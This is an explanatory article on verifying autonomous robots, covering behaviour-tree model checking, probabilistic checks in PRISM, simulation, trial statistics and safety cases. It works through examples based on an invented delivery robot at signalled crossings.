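Twelve states fit on a sheet of paper, but the number of states grows quickly. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) measured this on an artificial tree with 263 nodes. Modeling every node as a separate step gave about 2^226 possible states, and one check took 53 seconds. Treating each whole tick as a single step reduced this to about 1,000 states and 0.11 seconds.

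In early work on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of software libraries for building robots, Yang and Holvoet (2022) automatically translated a decision-making program into states that a model checker could read. Their paper, *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS*, reported that the method couldn't use live sensor data and that the number of states could grow too large to check. They therefore proposed a companion program that would check only the current state while the robot was running. *AS2FM* (2025) addresses the second limit differently. It translates the whole control system of a ROS 2 robot, including its behaviour trees, for statistical model checking, which samples random runs of the model instead of visiting every state. This method can handle larger systems, but it gives an estimate instead of a proof.

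### An underwater vehicle and a drone

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, compares 11 case studies. One covers an underwater vehicle from a DARPA project that follows a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. The vehicle has no GPS, its sonar gives a limited view, and currents push it about. Serbinowska and Johnson (2022) had already checked its behaviour tree in *BehaVerify*.

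The vehicle has five warnings: low battery, emergency stop, home reached, obstacle and sensor degradation. The first check was whether each warning always triggered its own surfacing task, which was true only for low battery. The second check was for a weaker property, that some surfacing task would start in the same tick, and this was true for every warning except home reached. With the best encoding, each pair of checks took less than four seconds. Somebody still has to decide which property the vehicle needs and whether the failures matter.

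These checks also start from the obstacle warning. If the sonar misses an obstacle, the software sets no warning, so the property holds even when the vehicle hits the obstacle. The workshop report lists the uncertain and only partly observable surroundings as the open problem in this case.

In 2026, Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a drone's behaviour tree that other researchers had published and analysed. They added a rule that the drone must land when its battery is critical, and the model checker found a counterexample. Some nodes in the tree have memory, so they resume an unfinished task instead of starting again from the first child. If the battery is low, the drone starts a navigation task. If the battery then becomes critical, the tree resumes that task and skips the battery checks, so the drone doesn't land. The earlier analysis missed this because its specification didn't require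 checking the battery.

They also checked a simulated drone that a neural network steered around 22 obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The network's inputs were the drone's position and goal, so they could run it on all 10,000 combinations and record the outputs in a table. They tried two networks, one with 100% accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95%. Neither hit an obstacle, but the second could get stuck and never reach its goal. On a road, that could leave a robot in front of traffic. The table method is exact, but it is impractical for camera images, because even a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2^100 possible values.

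### Testing a probability

A rule such as "never command entry while the belief state is red" is either true or false of a model. The limit on wrong entries needs a model with probabilities. Suppose the invented robot is waiting at a red signal. In each second, there is a small chance q that it misreads the signal and enters. Otherwise, the signal turns green with a chance of 1 in 30 or stays red. If x is the chance that the robot eventually enters on red, then:

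x = q + (1 − q) × (29/30) × x

For small q, x is about 30q. If half of the robot's arrivals are at a red signal, it enters wrongly in about 15q of its crossings. In the notation of PRISM, a common probabilistic model checker, the requirement is:

P < 0.00001 [F wrong_entry]

The probability of eventually reaching a wrong entry must be below 1 in 100,000. If q is 1 in a million, the probability is 1.5 in 100,000 and the robot fails the requirement. If q is 1 in 2 million, the probability is 0.75 in 100,000 and the robot meets it. For a larger model, the program solves many such equations.

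The result is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) modelled a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light, which can harm the eyes. They represented the person, the detection system and the robot as separate state machines, and used the model checker PRISM to calculate the chance that someone comes within 3 m while the robot is moving between rows. They assumed that an ordinary detector has a 40% chance of detecting a person beyond 7 m and a 70% chance between 3 and 7 m, and that a better one has a 99% chance in both zones.

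If each detector had one independent chance to detect a person in each zone, the ordinary one would miss 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of people and the better one 1 in 10,000. This comparison is useful to a farmer or designer choosing between a better sensor and better warnings. But 1 in 10,000 would be far too optimistic as a safety figure, because a person behind a row of plants could be hidden in both zones.

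### When the formula is wrong

A model checker can also give the right answer to the wrong question. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, modelled a robot that inspects a nuclear store and must slow down when radiation reaches a warning level. They describe one property as a guarantee that this always happens, but the formula is:

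P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

Here rad = 1 means warning-level radiation and sw = 1 means the slower "Caution" mode. The formula requires every mission to include a moment when both are true. With the probabilities in the model, about two thirds of missions never encounter raised radiation, so the formula would be false even for a robot that always slowed down. Even if every mission included a warning, the formula would accept a robot that slowed down for the first and ignored the rest. The intended rule is that Caution mode follows whenever radiation reaches the warning level.

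A correct formula can also set a limit that is too loose. In an example from *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), a robot delivers mail between offices, and its chance of running out of power at each position away from the charger must be below 0.5. That limit may be enough to demonstrate the method, but it would allow a 40% chance of a flat battery, which few offices would accept.

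Even with the right formula and limit, the proof applies only to the model, which may omit conditions the robot meets on the street. Suppose that at 1 crossing in 10,000, an illuminated advertisement makes the invented robot read every red signal as green. Half of its arrivals there are at red, which adds 5 wrong entries per 100,000 crossings, five times the limit. The model above has no state for such an advertisement, so with q at 1 in 2 million it would still give 0.75 wrong entries per 100,000 crossings, and every step of the calculation would be correct. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require the team to justify not only the proof but also that the formal properties capture the intent of the safety requirements and that the model represents the robot and its surroundings well enough.

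*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) reports that researchers increasingly use these methods to generate a robot's decisions from a specification, instead of checking decisions already programmed. This removes some programming errors, but the guarantee still depends on the model.

### Simulation

With a simulator, developers can start testing before the robot exists, and they can safely repeat situations that are rare or dangerous on a real street, such as the robot moving in front of a bus. They still have to justify that they have tested enough. Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the tests cover every safety requirement, the features of the operating domain and their combinations, the operating scenarios, and "edge cases", which are unlikely events that could do a lot of harm. They acknowledge that there is no accepted standard for how much testing is enough for an autonomous system.

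Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, sort a warehouse vehicle's surroundings into 16 situations using four yes-or-no questions: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another vehicle is present. The chances of moving from each situation to another, or to a failure, come from testing, and a model checker combines them. In their example, the vehicle fails in 1% of steps when nothing is nearby and in 7% when a person is.

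A tester could cover all 16 situations and still learn little about some of the people in them, because "person present" could mean an adult in plain view or a child behind a shelf. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out any situation that didn't occur during testing, so a rare and dangerous one that testing missed gets a probability of zero. The query also needs a limit on the number of steps, because in a model where a run can end only in failure, any vehicle that can fail at all has a 100% chance of eventually failing.

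Random simulation wastes most of its runs on easy cases. If 1 combination of conditions in 100,000 causes a wrong entry, a tester needs about 100,000 runs to find one. A search can be much faster. The tester runs 100 simulated crossings and keeps the ten in which the robot came closest to breaking a rule. The tester then changes each slightly, for example by making an advertisement brighter, and repeats. The workshop report lists this kind of search among the methods for testing a fire-fighting drone. The search works well when the safety margin shrinks gradually. It is less useful if the robot seems to have plenty of margin until it reads red as green, although the tester may then be able to use the software's confidence in its reading as a guide.

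The share of simulated runs that fail can't be used as an accident rate, because the tester chose conditions likely to cause failures. Suppose the robot enters wrongly in 20 of 1,000 simulated crossings with a misleading light behind the signal. If 1 real crossing in 10,000 has such a light, these conditions contribute 0.02 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2 wrong entries per 100,000 crossings. The 1-in-10,000 figure has to come from a survey of real streets, because the simulator can't measure it.

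Simulators also leave things out. The workshop report describes a robot arm that grasps pieces of space debris. The team formalised 20 requirements and tested them in simulation and on physical equipment. Hardware limits caused problems for some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. The delivery robot's simulated camera might show the advertisement but not its reflection in a wet lens.

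One remedy is to connect real parts, such as the robot's own camera, to the simulation. Another is to run the same cases in the simulator and in the real world. If the robot misreads 1 in 1,000 difficult signals on the street but only 1 in 10,000 in the simulator, the simulated error rate is ten times too low. In a study of a robot that hands table legs to a person, researchers combined proof, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of one method to correct the models or requirements of another. This is probably the best way to use the three methods, though the report lists applying it beyond such narrow tasks as an open problem.

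### Physical trials

Trials on real streets include the wet lenses and odd reflections, but testers can't control when they occur. Testers therefore usually start on a closed site with dummies, then move to streets with an attendant who can stop the robot. If the attendant stops the robot at the kerb just as it starts to enter on red, nothing dangerous has happened, but the robot has still made the wrong decision. The trial plan should state, before any results are known, that this counts as a wrong entry. Drivers may also slow down when they see an attendant, so these trials are a poor way to measure how often a wrong entry injures someone.

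A published test standard may not help show that a robot is safe. ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2026) gained approval in July 2026. Its fifth part describes how to test the locomotion of robots with two, four or more legs. ISO states that the document is not intended for verifying or validating safety requirements, and it leaves testers to choose which aspects of performance to measure. A maker might use a good result to persuade a customer that its robot walks well, but would need separate evidence that the robot stops before it reaches a child.

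### How many crossings a trial needs

Suppose the invented robot's true rate of wrong entries is exactly at the limit of 1 in 100,000 crossings. The chance of n crossings without a wrong entry is then 0.99999^n, which falls to 5% at about 300,000 crossings. If the robot completes that many without a wrong entry, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below the limit. Here, 95% confidence means that a robot at or above the limit would pass such a trial at most 5% of the time.

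A longer trial can allow some failures:

| Wrong entries during the trial | Crossings needed | Time with 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 111 days |
| 1 | 474,000 | 176 days |
| 2 | 630,000 | 233 days |

The team has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 300,000 crossings but extends the test to 474,000 after one wrong entry, a robot exactly at the limit has two chances to pass. Their combined probability is 7.6%, so the confidence is only about 92%.

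The shortest trial also rejects many robots that meet the limit. A robot with half the permitted rate of wrong entries would complete 300,000 crossings without making one only 22% of the time, and a robot with a tenth of the permitted rate would do so 74% of the time. A company that wants to pass needs a robot much safer than the limit, or a longer trial.

Showing directly that the robots meet the injury goal would take 30 million crossings without a serious injury. The full fleet of 1,000 robots would need about three years to make that many, and if the robots only just met the goal, they would seriously injure about three people in that time. The team therefore tests for wrong entries instead and assumes that at most 1 in 100 of them causes a serious injury.

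Testing the planner and the safety monitor separately can still take a very large number of crossings. To show that the monitor catches at least 99% of the planner's errors, the team needs to see it catch about 300 errors in a row. A planner that errs once in 1,000 crossings takes about 300,000 crossings to make that many errors.

The calculation also assumes that the trial crossings are a fair sample of the later ones. Suppose 1 junction in 500 has a misleading light, and the robot enters wrongly on 1 in 10 crossings there. If it uses all junctions equally, it will enter wrongly on at least 1 in 5,000 crossings overall, 20 times the limit. A trial at 50 randomly chosen junctions has a 90% chance of including none of the bad ones, however many times the robot crosses at each, so adding junctions to the trial would help far more than adding crossings at the same junctions.

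### After a software change

A trial tests one version of the robot. If the company changes the software, the strictest policy is to restart the count from zero. A trial with 100 robots takes 111 days, so this policy would make monthly updates impossible. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to keep the count from the old version, and they need to work out how much of it they can justify keeping.

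Suppose an update affects only temporary signals at roadworks, which make up 1% of crossings. If the new software enters wrongly at 1 in 100 of these, it adds 1 wrong entry per 10,000 crossings overall, which is ten times the limit. To add less than the limit, its error rate at temporary signals must be below 1 in 1,000. Showing this takes about 3,000 such crossings without a wrong entry, a hundredth of the original trial. But wrong entries at temporary signals alone could then account for the entire limit, so a careful team would test more.

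This saving depends on showing that the change doesn't affect the other 99% of crossings. An engineer may be able to show this for one changed rule in the planner. But retraining a neural network can change its output for any image, so the old count is much weaker evidence for the new network. The team can run the recorded images from the trial through the new software and examine every case where it decides differently. This is a good check on decisions at the kerb, but once the new software would have moved the robot differently, the recording no longer matches what the camera would have seen.

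Repeated trials also make a lucky pass more likely. A company that tests 20 versions, each exactly at the limit, can expect one to get through 300,000 crossings by chance. A reviewer should therefore ask about the failed trials as well as the successful one.

### Building the safety case

Hawkins and colleagues draw the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links claims to their supporting arguments and evidence. The top claim is that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life. This is supported by two claims, that the robot is sufficiently safe inside its operating domain and that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. To support the first, the team argues that it has sufficiently mitigated all hazardous scenarios because it designed and developed the robot to satisfy the safe operating concept. Lower in the diagram, each safety requirement needs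 its own evidence.

Black squares on the diagram mark items that the team must also show can be trusted. The list of hazardous scenarios has one because mitigating every scenario on the list achieves little if the list is incomplete.

Version 1.1 of SACE, from July 2026, revised the documents and argument for stage 8. The verification strategy explains why the chosen methods are sufficient together. The plan lists the specific tests or proofs, with a justification for each. The log records who did what and when, including any problems and how the testers fixed them, and a separate document contains the results. The log matters because a results table with 500 passes looks the same whether the robot passed every test on the first attempt or the fourth.

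For each requirement that the team checks by testing, it must argue that the robot passed, that the tests were sufficient for the operating domain, and that the testing was trustworthy. Here is a small part of such a case for the invented robot:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In its operating domain, the robot wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 100,000 crossings |
| Operating domain | The 60 signalled crossings in one town, from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. all year, except in snow or ice |
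| Argument | A robot at the limit or worse would pass this trial less than 5% of the time |
| Evidence: result | 310,000 crossings without a wrong entry, a length fixed in advance |
| Evidence: places | All 60 crossings, in proportion to their planned use |
| Evidence: measurement | Roadside cameras recorded the signal and the robot's position |
| Evidence: version | The trial used the same hardware and software as the robots for sale |
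| Evidence: conditions | The trial ran in dry and wet weather, from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m., between April and September |

One link in this argument is weak. The count is long enough, the cameras are independent of the robot, and nobody changed the software.

The main weakness is that every trial crossing took place in daylight, although the operating domain includes evenings and winter. If a fifth of the crossings in service are after dark and the robot enters wrongly at 1 in 1,000 of them, its overall rate of wrong entries would be at least 20 times the limit, and the trial would not have detected the problem. The company could restrict the robot to daylight and give up evening deliveries, or run a new trial with the same mix of conditions as in service, in which about 60,000 of 300,000 crossings would have to be after dark.

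### Keeping the case true in service

The top claim covers the robot's whole operating life, but both the streets and the software change after the robot goes into service. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a review that found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and prone to error.

A proposed method called "continuous assurance" has three phases. Before the robot goes into service, the team marks the claims that depend on an assumption and attaches a monitor to each. While the robot works, the software reopens a claim if its assumption fails or confidence in it drops below a set level, such as 0.95. After an update or a persistent alert, the team collects the changes, monitor logs and incident reports. It then sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and decides which evidence to renew first based on cost and importance for safety.

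So far they have built only the first phase. Their software runs PRISM again whenever someone saves a changed property, then redraws the corresponding part of the safety case, which keeps the diagram consistent with the results. The software would not correct a formula like the one about radiation, because it redraws the argument from whatever formula the engineers wrote.

The company can continue the trial using service data from the hypothetical fleet. The 1,000 robots make 27,000 crossings a day, so at the maximum allowed rate they would make a wrong entry about every four days. At that rate, the chance of three wrong entries in the first two days is less than 2%. If that happened, the company would have good reason to re-examine the claim and keep the robots off the crossings, without waiting for somebody to get hurt.

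Since a misread signal looks normal in a robot's own log, the company could compare each robot's position with the city's records of when the signals changed. The company should also log minor incidents. The harmless collision between a delivery robot and a bus in Tallinn in 2020 would have been a good reason to re-examine any safety claim about buses.

### Confirmation bias

Safety cases carry a risk of confirmation bias because the company's engineers start with the conclusion that the robot is sufficiently safe, then look for evidence to support it. The engineers also depend on the company for their salaries and know the launch date, which can add pressure to reach that conclusion. A reviewer who receives 300 pages of orderly argument may check whether its steps connect instead of whether the robot is safe.

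This can happen without dishonesty. The first researchers to analyse the drone's behaviour tree checked only the properties they had thought of, and no one found the landing fault until someone asked about the battery.

One reply is that engineers have the same bias without a safety case. A checklist or a set of test reports also reflects what its authors hoped to find, and it is harder to challenge. In the example above, a reader can find the weak step in the argument because the trial's hours appear next to the hours of service. This reply holds only if someone outside the project reads the safety case, so a company that keeps its case confidential loses much of the benefit.

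Another reply is to change how people write the case. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention eliminative reasoning, in which confidence in a claim rises as the team rules out reasons it might be false. For the crossing claim, those reasons might include darkness, an untested junction, a changed network and a miscounted entry. Any doubt the team can't rule out stays in the document. The black squares in SACE serve a similar purpose, but every claim in SACE is still that something is safe or sufficient. A separate team whose job is to argue that the robot is unsafe would be a stronger remedy, provided its pay doesn't depend on the launch.

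A company can also measure how well its reviewers resist the bias. It could plant ten errors, such as a trial at the wrong time of day, in a copy of the safety case and count how many the reviewers find. If they miss half the planted errors, they have probably missed some of the real ones too.
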